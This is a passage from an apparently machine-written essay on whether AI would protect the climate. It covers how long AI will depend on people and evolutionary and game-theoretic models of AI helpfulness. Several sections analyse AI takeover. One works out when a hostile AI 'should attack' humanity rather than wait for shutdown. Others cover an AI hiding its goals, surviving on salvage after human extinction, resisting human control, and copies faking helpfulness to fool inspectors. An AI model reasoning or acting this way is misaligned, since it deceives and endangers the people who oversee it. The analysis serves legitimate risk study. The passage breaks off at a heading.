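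McDougal told Ratcliffe that he would like to think a planetary intelligence could not be at war with living things, just as a brain cannot be at war with its body. But people let surgeons remove part of the body to save the rest, and a planetary brain might see the species heating the planet as a part to remove. The extract from his book leaves open whether such an intelligence would be "inimical to human flourishing". In the interview he also says that people must teach AI ethics, and compares this to raising "responsible gods". People's safety would then depend on alignment, even if the planetary brain did not need them.

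The best reply comes from looking at where emissions from energy use arise:

emissions = people × energy per person × emissions per unit of energy

An AI could cut these emissions by 90 per cent by removing nine people in ten, or by replacing most fossil fuels with clean power without reducing the population or its energy use. Clean power would also be useful to the AI, and helping people build it would give them less reason to resist.

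Removing people would not cool the planet quickly, either. Much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries, so Russell's AI would still have to remove it. There would even be some extra warming at first, because small particles from human activity, such as burning fuel, offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases and would fall out of the air within weeks if that activity stopped. The Royal Society estimates that these particles offset about a quarter of the warming from greenhouse gases. If the observed 1.24 °C is what remains after that offset, the greenhouse gases alone would have caused about 1.65 °C, and the particles are offsetting about 0.4 °C.

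An AI that only wanted to limit warming would therefore do better to replace power stations than to attack people. It might still override people who refused to give up coal. It might also want to take farmland, which covers nearly half of the world's habitable land, to grow forests that store carbon.

### Particles in the stratosphere

An AI could also cool the planet without cutting people's emissions, by reflecting more sunlight. In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way. Particle.news' *Royal Society Says Coordinated Sun‑Dimming Could Cool Earth* reports the society's estimate that 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year could cool the Earth by about 1 °C, at a cost in the low tens of billions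 of dollars a year. Delivering 12 million tonnes in 20-tonne loads would take 600,000 flights a year, or about 1,640 a day.

The flights would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted the cooling, perhaps for centuries, because the droplets soon fall out of the air. The Royal Society expects that if the flights stopped, the climate would return close to its uncooled state within one to two decades. After 1 °C of cooling, the planet would warm by 0.5 to 1 °C per decade, which is about two to four times today's rate and too fast for many ecosystems to adapt.

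Even if the flights continued, average rainfall would be lower than without them, some regions might see worse changes in rainfall, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic. These problems would hurt farmers and fish much more than machines. An AI that wanted only a cool planet might be satisfied with a treatment that kept its data centres running, even if the rains failed elsewhere.

Nobody yet knows whether the method is reliable. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of research nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out three phases of research before monitored cooling could begin. Together they would cost about $370 million to $1.4 billion and take 10 to 22 years if run one after another. An AI might speed up the computer modelling, but it would still have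 to wait for real particles to spread through the air. The Royal Society warns that even after cooling began, it might take decades to confirm the effect on surface temperatures.

### Sunshades in space

In August 2026 Elon Musk proposed a sunshade, a swarm of "sentient satellites" that would block some sunlight before it reached the Earth. Ecarma (2026) reports in *Musk's wild new plan to save the world* that Musk argued clean energy alone could not prevent the severe extinctions that come every 100 million years or so. Under his proposal, machines would do the cooling that Lovelock attributed to living things.

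The Planetary Sunshade Institute, a non-profit, has compared several sunshade designs. Daily Baltic's *Scientists outline satellite sunshade to cool Earth* (2026) describes one with more than 5,000 spinning reflectors, each 40 kilometres wide with paper-thin blades. They would block about 1 per cent of sunlight and cool the Earth by about 1 °C. Together, the reflectors would weigh about 70 million tonnes. Launching them 100 tonnes at a time would take 700,000 launches, or ten a day for about 190 years, so the researchers propose to mine the material and build the reflectors on the Moon.

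*给地球降温，“太空遮阳伞”可行吗* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that this is about 1,500 times the mass of everything people have ever launched. The institute gives no reliable total cost, but Chantal Cappelletti, an engineer who worked on the study, said it might reach tens of trillions of dollars. The report suggests that people might be able to start within 20 to 40 years. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni thinks a working shade is unlikely before the end of the century. A dust cloud held in place by spacecraft using electric fields would need much less material.

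If an AI could build and maintain such a shade, it could also offset the Sun's slow brightening. After a billion years, the shade would have to block about 9 per cent of sunlight, which would take about 45,000 reflectors of the same design. The AI would have plenty of time to add them, but it would have to keep replacing worn-out reflectors and steering the rest, because objects between the Earth and the Sun drift out of position. If the shade failed, full sunlight would return and the cooling would probably disappear over a decade or two, as it would with particles.

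People and machines could also disagree about what temperature an adjustable shade should maintain. A planet 6 °C colder, roughly as cold as in the last ice age, would suit many data centres but ruin much of today's farmland.

### What living things would still offer an AI

Engineered cooling could do much of what Lovelock expected the biosphere to do. Rocks would still remove some carbon dioxide on a lifeless planet, though according to *Atmospheric Evolution* (2017) it is hard to separate the effects of rocks and living things on climate regulation. Suppose that without life, carbon dioxide eventually rose to ten times its present level. Each doubling adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, so a tenfold rise would add about 13. Blocking 1 per cent of sunlight removes about 2.4 watts per square metre, so a shade would have to block about 5.4 per cent to compensate. That would take about 27,000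 reflectors, far more than people could build today, though an AI able to build in space might manage it.

Cheap and reliable cooling would weaken the case for both restricting people and protecting forests. An AI would have less reason to close a coal plant if it could cancel the plant's warming at little cost. People might then keep their freedom to pollute but lose any protection they had gained from the AI's need for a living planet.

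Neither method is ready yet, and both could fail if a war or disaster stopped the flights or cut off the supply of new reflectors. Living things repair and replace themselves without airfields or launch sites. Forests and plankton remove carbon too slowly to fully offset the rapid warming that would follow a sudden failure, but they would limit how much carbon dioxide had built up before it. A cautious AI might keep them for that reason, and they removed carbon for hundreds of millions of years before people existed.

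## How long will AI depend on people?

Computers still need people to repair them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, proposes a way to tell when that dependence ends in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). Her test is whether AI systems and their machinery could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks they might pass it within five years and more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036.

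Her definition requires growth as well as survival. Whether AI meets it depends on both how capable AI is and what people have built. An AI could give exact instructions for running a power station and still lose its electricity because the station had no robots to carry them out.

### What the machines would have to do

Suppose a chip in a data centre burns out after everyone has died. A robot has to fit a spare, and when the spares run out, other machines have to make more. That requires quartz from a mine, furnaces to turn it into silicon, and a factory with lithography machines to print circuits on the silicon. The lithography machines wear out too, so there must be factories to make them and the lenses, pumps and motors inside them. All of this needs electricity, so robots also have to mend power lines and replace solar panels. To keep growing, the machines would have to find new ore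 when a mine ran out, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as a solar storm that damages the grid.

In late 2026 people still do some of the work at every step.

| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | balance supply and demand | mend lines, maintain power stations |
| Mining | drive trucks at some large mines | set explosives, repair machinery |
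| Chip factories | process wafers and carry them between tools | repair and adjust tools, trace faults |
| Chipmaking equipment | cut and measure precision parts | assemble, install and service the equipment |
| Robots | weld, cut and move parts | run the assembly lines, repair the robots |

Chip makers can't find enough of these people, and they wouldn't need so many if their factories could run themselves. The head of TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, said in June 2026 that the company's biggest shortage was talent, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026). Morales (2026) reports in *US chip fabs face massive 157,000 worker shortfall* that chip factories in the United States may be short of up to 157,000 engineers and technicians by 2030.

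Robots are improving quickly from a low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 but only 16,000 humanoids, most of which could do little useful work. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Other counts range from 19,100 to more than 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*). Over 60 per cent of Counterpoint's total went to entertainment, research and education, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, so the world's factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, but most of the growth came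 from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops (东方财富网, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*).

Industrial use of humanoid robots is only beginning. Tesla has started making its Optimus humanoid in California and may ship it to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

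The robots are also still unreliable in unfamiliar places. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoid robots completed 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes that were new to them, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. If each task succeeded or failed independently, a robot with that success rate would complete ten in a row about once in 330 attempts. To have an even chance of completing 100 in a row, it would need to succeed at each task 99.3 per cent of the time. A person can step in when a robot fails, but self-sufficient machines would have to recover from their own mistakes.

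### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never comes.

In Lee's experience, machines spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he watched sidewalk robots from the company Starship deliver lunches at a university. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because they need human maintenance and profit margins are thin. After someone builds a humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities, Lee expects it to take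 another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more cheap, reliable ones.

Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does, in which case better software could quickly make existing designs useful. Lee points to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, a much harder task for a robot than dancing. Figure's results slightly support Cotra's view. A model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9 per cent of the trials, so most of the improvement came from training. But folding a towel requires much less dexterity than repairing a lithography machine.

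Durability may be the bigger obstacle. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, whereas Lee imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. If 20 million robots could replace them and each lasted 20 years, factories would have to make 1 million a year to maintain that number. If each robot broke down once a week, people or machines would have to do about a billion repairs a year.

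Making enough robots looks easier. Counterpoint's figures for the first nine months of 2026 imply about 51,000 humanoids a year. If output doubled every year, manufacturers would have made 20 million in about nine years, and if it doubled every two years, in about 15. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which Denain and Rivière think could now support about 500,000 humanoids a year. They expect that limit to rise, and consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. So the numbers alone don't rule out Cotra's date. (Making 10 million a year would itself take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, at least until robots could build robots.)

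### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. An AI that had read every textbook might have as much trouble restarting the factories as the remaining people would.

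Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these skills because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could do the job badly at first and then improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be profitable, because a factory without staff would save on salaries but might not print chips any faster, and he suspects that the routine jobs are automated already. The hiring shortages support Cotra's view that automation is profitable, since they suggest that a lack of people limits how many factories companies can open. But they also support Lee's view that the work is hard to automate, because many of the workers companies lack are trained engineers and technicians, whose skills are the hardest to copy.

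Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chips depend on thousands of components whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays and code together. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen eventually but thinks it might take decades.

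Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Lee would make his date earlier if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids rose quickly, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs. If specialised robots improved but few companies bought humanoids, he would expect people to keep doing the last 1 per cent of each job. Cotra would make her date later if general-purpose robotics stalled, or if machines failed to take over more of the steps in producing AI. She wants somebody to count the people at each step and track the total. The 2026 shipments meet only part of Lee's test, because the numbers are rising fast but most of the robots entertain or teach people rather than do their jobs.

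The number of people AI needs matters long before it reaches zero. Cotra notes that if AI needed only 1,000 people, a few volunteers or captives might be enough to keep it going. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the remaining tasks are scattered and a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. If machines did 99 per cent of the work of 20 million people, the rest would still require 200,000 people.

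Lee also expects that AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. Skilled workers would then lose their leverage first. A technician who refused to work could be hard to replace today, but an AI that supplied the knowledge would need only someone else willing to follow its instructions.

### What language models predicted

Hiroshi Yamakawa, whose plan for living with superintelligence depends partly on how long people stay useful, looked for an answer by questioning language models. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that machines would need to survive alone, including self-repair, energy supply, finding raw materials and self-replication. He drew up the list with ChatGPT's help. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each technology from 1, solvable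 within a few years, to 5, which might take over a century. They rated it under four conditions:

- people help on the spot
- people help from a distance, by remote control and by sending supplies
- AI systems on Earth get no help
- AI systems in space get no help

Yamakawa did this five times. In four of the runs, every technology became harder as human help decreased. With full help, all the technologies might take several decades, and with remote help, just under a century. Without help on Earth, the estimates in two of these four runs were a century or more for many of the technologies, and in the other two they were several decades to a century for nearly all of them. Yamakawa concluded that full independence from human support would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology.

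The fifth run gave the opposite order. Gemini, whose ratings had agreed with ChatGPT's the first time, now rated most of the technologies easiest for AI alone in space and hardest with people helping. Yamakawa suggested reasons this might be right, such as plentiful sunlight and freedom from regulation. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's ratings were not stable from one run to the next.

These ratings are very weak evidence about dates. The models measured nothing and repeated what people had written, and the version of ChatGPT in the first run had little training data from after September 2021. Because the models were trained on much the same text, their four similar answers are closer to one opinion than to four. "Over a century" came from the scale that Yamakawa gave them, so a model that only rated a problem as very hard would have appeared to predict a date. An AI could also mend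 a power line without two of the hardest items on the list, judging by human ethics and building an ethics of its own. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much, though he adds that human forecasts may be little better. His list is more useful than the dates, because researchers could check each item against what machines can do.

### Killing everyone too early

Even a hostile AI would have to take this dependence into account. Yudkowsky once said that losing to a powerful AI would be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that an AI that killed everyone at once today would probably not survive either. It would lose the power-station workers Turchin mentioned in his letter and the engineers in many countries who know how to replace its chips, which last about five to seven years.

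An AI might believe it could work everything out alone, but it couldn't be sure without trying, and it would be risking its whole future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could persuade or force the right workers to help, but it would need a great many of them across the world. AI Impacts grants that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but answers that such an AI would also have less reason to seize everything people have.

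This argument restrains only an AI that understands it. One reader in the discussion of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI) imagines a much weaker system that acts out the part of an evil AI, cripples the world's computers and power supplies, and finds only after people have died that nobody is left to maintain it.

An AI also doesn't have to be certain of surviving to attack people, and its dependence on them protects them less the more likely they are to shut it down. Suppose it would be safe once it had secured its supply chain, but there is a 30 per cent chance that people will shut it down before then. Waiting gives it a 70 per cent chance of survival. If an early attack has a 90 per cent chance of working and the AI then has a 60 per cent chance of rebuilding, attacking gives it only a 54 per cent chance, so it should wait. If the chance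 of a shutdown were 50 per cent, waiting would give it only a 50 per cent chance, so it should attack.

### Rebuilding from salvage

People disagree about how likely an AI would be to rebuild. Some writers on AI safety imagine that everyone has died and an AI as able as a brilliant engineer is left with one chip to run on, a solar panel, and two remote-controlled robots. The grid fails within days or weeks, but the AI runs on solar power. The robots collect chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. They build crude new robots from car parts. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and clean.

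Eventually the AI would have to make chips. It wouldn't need to copy today's supply chain, which companies have designed for low cost rather than simplicity. Electron-beam machines can draw very fine circuits and are much simpler than the equipment in the most advanced factories. They are far too slow for commercial production, but an AI that didn't have to sell its chips could make up for that by building warehouses full of these machines.

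Critics of this scenario reply that each generation of home-made robots might be worse than the last. Suppose each of the two original robots can build two more before it wears out, but robots in each later generation build 20 per cent fewer successors apiece than those in the one before. The generations would number 2, 4, about 6, about 8 and about 8 again, then shrink until none were left. Starting with 1,000 good robots in a warehouse would give the AI much more time to improve its methods. The scenario also assumes that such a capable AI can run on very little hardware. If running each robot took thousands of chips, salvaged hardware would support far fewer robots.

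The AI could survive on salvaged chips only if they lasted longer than it took to relearn how to make them. If chips last six years and restarting the industry takes decades, as Lee guesses, the AI would fail if it ran every chip at once. But if it used a tenth of them at a time and the rest didn't age in storage, the supply would last 60 years, which could be long enough. Salvage is therefore a weakness in the AI Impacts argument, though an AI that had a choice would probably still prefer to secure its factories first.

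### Surviving, growing and growing fast

An AI relying on salvage would survive without people, but its supply of chips would shrink. It would meet Cotra's definition only once it could make more chips than it lost. Even then, it might grow faster with people. One commenter on the AI Impacts argument expects the cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

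Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, predicts that AI will first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, before robots replace them. Fully automated factories might then double the number of robots in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

Suppose an AI's robots can double in number every year without help, and output depends only on the total hours that robots and people work. If people work *h* hours for each hour that robots work, and then all the people stop, the robots need log₂(1 + *h*) years to bring output back to its previous level.

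| Human work for each hour of robot work | Delay if people stop |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3.5 years |
| 1 hour | 1 year |
| 15 minutes | 4 months |
| 6 minutes | 7 weeks |

If an AI needs people to survive, they can threaten to end it by refusing to work, but if they only speed it up, they can threaten no more than a delay, which shrinks as the robots multiply. If people did 15 minutes of work for each hour of robot work, the AI would keep 80 per cent of its output without them. In the main example of Mohseni's model, that is the point at which exchange alone stopped leaving people better off. An AI racing a rival might still offer people a lot to avoid losing four months, but one with no rivals could wait.

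People could prolong AI's dependence on them by keeping machines out of some essential jobs. Yamakawa considers this and warns that an AI that wanted to survive might resist, which could turn a useful relationship into a hostile one.

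## Does a shared benefit lead anyone to protect it?

As long as AI needs people to mend power lines and run chip factories, a climate that harms people will harm AI too. But this doesn't mean any particular AI, or the company that owns it, will pay to protect the climate. A stable climate is a public good. If one company cuts its emissions, a rival that does nothing gets the same cooler weather for its data centres.

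Suppose ten AI developers can each spend 1 unit on protecting the climate. Each unit spent produces benefits worth 3 units, which the ten share equally, so each developer gets 0.3. A developer therefore loses 0.7 on its own contribution. But if all ten contribute, each spends 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2.

| Other developers that contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from not contributing |
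|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.7 |

In every row, a player who doesn't contribute is better off by 0.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, so all ten could understand the climate perfectly and still let it get worse.

Developers have more reason to contribute when there are fewer of them. A developer that received more than a third of the benefits would contribute even if nobody else did, because it would get back more than the 1 it spent. A single AI that ran the whole economy would therefore have a better reason to protect the climate than ten rival AIs would. But people would have less bargaining power with a single AI, because they can bargain for more when AIs compete for their help. The example also overstates the developers' return, since most of the benefits of a stable climate go to people outside the industry. If even half the benefits went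 to outsiders, a developer would get back only 0.15 for each unit it spent.

A charge of more than 0.7 on every developer that failed to contribute would solve the problem, if somebody imposed it. People often impose such penalties on one another. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites experiments by Fehr and Gächter, who found that cooperation lasts when players can punish each other, and by Gürerk and colleagues, who found that people choose to move to groups that punish. But punishing takes effort and benefits the whole group, so enforcement is also a public good.

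### Data centres as a present case

For now, companies make these decisions, and their interest in a stable climate competes with their interest in growth. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects that they will use about 950 in 2030 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, April 2026). The 2025 figure was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world consumed (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*, 2026). But data centres' use grew by 17 per cent that year, and AI-focused data centres' use by 50 per cent, while the world's grew by 3 per cent.

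Efficiency gains have not stopped this growth. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but companies keep introducing uses, such as video generation and AI agents, that can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

Developers in a hurry also have a reason to accept dirtier power. Grid connections take so long in the United States that some developers are building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. The IEA thinks these could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States, even though a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses. A developer that waited for clean power would bear the whole cost of the delay, but its rivals would benefit just as much from the lower emissions.

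That benefit is tiny for any one company. The IEA expects emissions associated with data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or only about 2 per cent of emissions from electricity generation. Climate scientists estimate that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. If a developer responsible for a tenth of those 350 million tonnes eliminated its emissions for ten years, it would prevent less than 0.0002 °C of warming, which would not make its servers run any better. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's latest outlook puts the world on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century, although carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

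Technology companies are nevertheless the largest corporate buyers of long-term contracts for renewable power, according to slides from the IEA (2025). Such a contract can give a company a predictable electricity price and a better reputation, neither of which it has to share with its rivals. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI elsewhere could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. Economic growth from AI could add 1 to 4 per cent to energy demand over the same period, so the two effects might roughly cancel out.

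### When competition rewards helping people

Competition among AI systems might still favour the ones that help people, even if nobody planned it. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examine this possibility in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, starting from Butler's conjecture that machines will be kind because they depend on people. They call an AI's behaviour "aligned" if it serves people but leaves the AI somewhat worse off. This definition doesn't require the AI to care about anyone, so "helpful" is a clearer word.

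Their model works like this:

1. AI systems belong to lineages. A lineage might be all the running copies of one family of models, which share software and infrastructure.
2. In each round of training and deployment, a copy either uses all its resources to produce more copies or gives up a fraction *c* of them to help people.
3. Each round has a probability *p* of a shared failure, such as a fault in the common software, which disables every copy at once.
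4. After a failure, people restore helpful copies with probability *s* and unhelpful ones with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage may also be able to restore some copies itself.
5. The lineages that grow fastest over many rounds come to make up nearly all AI.

Suppose first that people restore copies at random, so that *s* is one half. Helping people then never gives a lineage an advantage over its rivals. Its help might make people healthier and richer, and they might build more power stations as a result, but rival lineages can use those power stations too, so the helpful lineage has spent its own resources on a public good. If helping takes 5 per cent of its resources each round, its size relative to an unhelpful rival will fall to about 8 per cent of the starting value after 50 rounds (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

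Targeted restoration is a benefit that rivals don't share. In the extreme case, people restore every helpful copy and no unhelpful ones, and the lineage can restore nothing itself. A lineage that never helps then dies out at the first failure. One that always helps gets through failures well but grows 5 per cent more slowly in every ordinary round. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run mixes helping and not helping, because helping protects it against failures but too much slows its growth between them.

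Let *h* be the lineage's own capacity to restore copies, as a fraction of the human capacity. If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

The favoured share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second lowers the result to account for the unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake, and the third lowers it for the copies that the lineage can restore without people.

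If the failure probability is 0.02, the cost of helping is 0.05, the targeting accuracy is 0.95, and the lineage's own capacity is a tenth of the human one, the formula gives 0.40 − 0.054 − 0.109, or about 0.24. This means selection favours lineages that help people about a quarter of the time. The next table uses the same failure probability and cost, but varies the other two numbers.

| AI's own restoration capacity (human capacity = 1) | Perfect targeting | 95% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
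|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 24% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13% | 0 |
| 0.32 | 9% | 0 | 0 |

At 95 per cent accuracy, the favoured share reaches zero once AI's own capacity passes about 0.32, so helpfulness can disappear well before AI's capacity matches human capacity.

These figures are for copies that act independently, which lets a lineage mix the two kinds of behaviour. But copies of the same software may well all act alike, and Lo and Zhao calculate that selection then favours either constant help or none. With the numbers above, it favours constant help only if AI's own capacity is below about 3 per cent of the human one, so at a tenth of human capacity the 24 per cent falls to zero.

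Rewards in normal rounds work better than rescue. If people also give helpful copies extra computing power or money in these rounds, and the difference in expected reward is at least as large as the resources a copy uses to help, selection favours helping all the time. At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward worth about 5.6 per cent of a copy's resources would be enough.

Punishment is less reliable. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping uses 10 per cent of a copy's resources, inspectors misjudge one copy in ten, and an unhelpful copy can use 15 per cent of its resources to fake helpfulness. A penalty favours real help only if it takes away between about 12 and 56 per cent of a copy's growth. Below that range, copies do better by not helping and accepting the penalty, and above it they do better by faking helpfulness, because a copy that really helps can still be penalised by mistake.

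### How the advantage can disappear

An AI lineage could put resources into its own backups instead of into helping people. Once a unit of resources restores more copies through backups than through helping people, selection favours stopping the help entirely over reducing it. Growth alone can have the same effect. If a fixed number of human engineers has to look after more and more copies, each copy can expect less from them, so a lineage that can do some of that work itself gains less by pleasing them.

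People may also stop checking which AI systems are helpful, because everyone benefits from the results whether or not they help with the checking. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, people who check have fewer descendants than people who don't, and they die out over the generations. This is the least realistic part of the model, because a government can tax everyone and pay inspectors. But any country could still be tempted to leave the expensive testing of AI systems to its neighbours.

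Even when selection favours some help, there may be too little to sustain the human population. Suppose a helpful act does people as much good as an unhelpful one does harm, and AI's influence on people keeps growing as AI increasingly outnumbers them. The human population will then eventually shrink unless at least half of AI's acts are helpful, so 24 per cent would be too little. If a helpful act did four times as much good as an unhelpful one did harm, a fifth would be enough.

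Lo and Zhao's most reassuring result is that AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive the number of people to zero, however little it helps them. As the number of people falls, they restore fewer copies of the AI after each failure, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably not survive, but Lo and Zhao's result doesn't require the AI to understand that it depends on people. However, their equations would allow the human population to fall from eight billion to a few thousand. They also assume a limit to the harm that AI can do within one human generation, which excludes a sudden attack.

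Chance strongly affects the outcome when AI can restore some copies itself. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, varying only the timing of the failures. In 52 per cent of the runs, helpful behaviour reached the level people needed within ten human generations. In runs with few early failures, AI could outgrow people before that happened.

Lo and Zhao say that the inputs are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are not forecasts. The failure probability is especially uncertain, because nobody has a record of cases in which a failure destroyed every copy of a model and people did not restore it. They tried 400,000 combinations of values, assuming AI could not restore itself, and selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them. Adding a reward worth 20 per cent of a copy's resources raised this to 36 per cent. The percentages depend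 on the ranges they chose, but the size of the increase suggests that people should not rely on rescue alone.

### Do AI agents look after what they share?

Researchers have tested language models in small versions of these situations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents live off a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. Each run has five agents, all using the same model, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). If the lake can hold 100 tonnes of fish and the fish left each month double by the next, the agents can take 10 tonnes each month indefinitely. If they take 15 tonnes each, the lake will be empty in the second month. Only the largest models of the time sustained the resource, and the best of them had a survival rate below 54 per cent. The agents did better when they could talk to each other.

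Today's models are far more capable, so those scores are out of date, but more capable models don't necessarily share better. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which models built for reasoning tended to leave others to contribute to a public good. An agent that works out the table for the ten developers correctly will see that it gains 0.7 by not contributing.

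Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, studied groups of ten agents. Each agent decided how much of its wealth to put into a shared pool, which the researchers tripled and divided equally among the group. The agents began by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth, and this fell by about 3 percentage points a round. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that always gave all its wealth, contributions roughly held steady, and with two such programs, contributions rose. Showing all the agents what each had contributed helped about as much as using one such program.

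The improvement didn't last. When the agents then played a single round with strangers, those that had played alongside the generous programs gave no more than the others. Even in the original groups, agents with generous partners gave less relative to what they expected the rest of the group to give. The models in this study, such as GPT-4.1, are now old, but the result is a reason not to infer an AI's values from its good behaviour in a group.

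### Cooperation when nothing is at stake

Lovelock expected machines to protect the climate because they would lose by its collapse. An AI that reasons this way should contribute more when it has more to lose. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game that other researchers had designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings.

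The target makes this game more like the stag hunt than the ten developers' problem. If the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent, a player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps 20 when the group succeeds, while players who all contribute nothing keep an average of 4. If the risk is 10 per cent, players who all contribute nothing keep an average of 36. In the original experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

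Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although there was then no catastrophe to prevent. When the instructions stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, two of these models cut their contributions at zero risk from about 20 units to 0.3 and 1.4. Even with that instruction, only one model clearly gave more at high risk than at low risk. When the researchers separately asked which choice would earn more, three models mostly answered correctly but then contributed as before.

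People might welcome an AI that contributes its share out of habit, though a change in its instructions might remove the habit. The habit is no evidence for Lovelock's argument, because it doesn't depend on what the AI stands to lose. Strong caution could explain why a player gives the same amount at low and high risk, but not why it gives anything at zero risk.

Cooperation in this game was also fragile. When five copies of a model that always contributed exactly its share played with one model that tended to stop contributing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if players copied whoever earned more. Within a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best, and groups became less likely to reach the target. In a larger population that mixed at random, the model that contributed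 its exact share did best at moderate and high risk. Whether selection favors free-riding therefore depends heavily on whom each AI competes with. The study covered one game and five models of the kind that companies might run in large numbers, with only ten games for each condition.

### When agents want to help but get in each other's way

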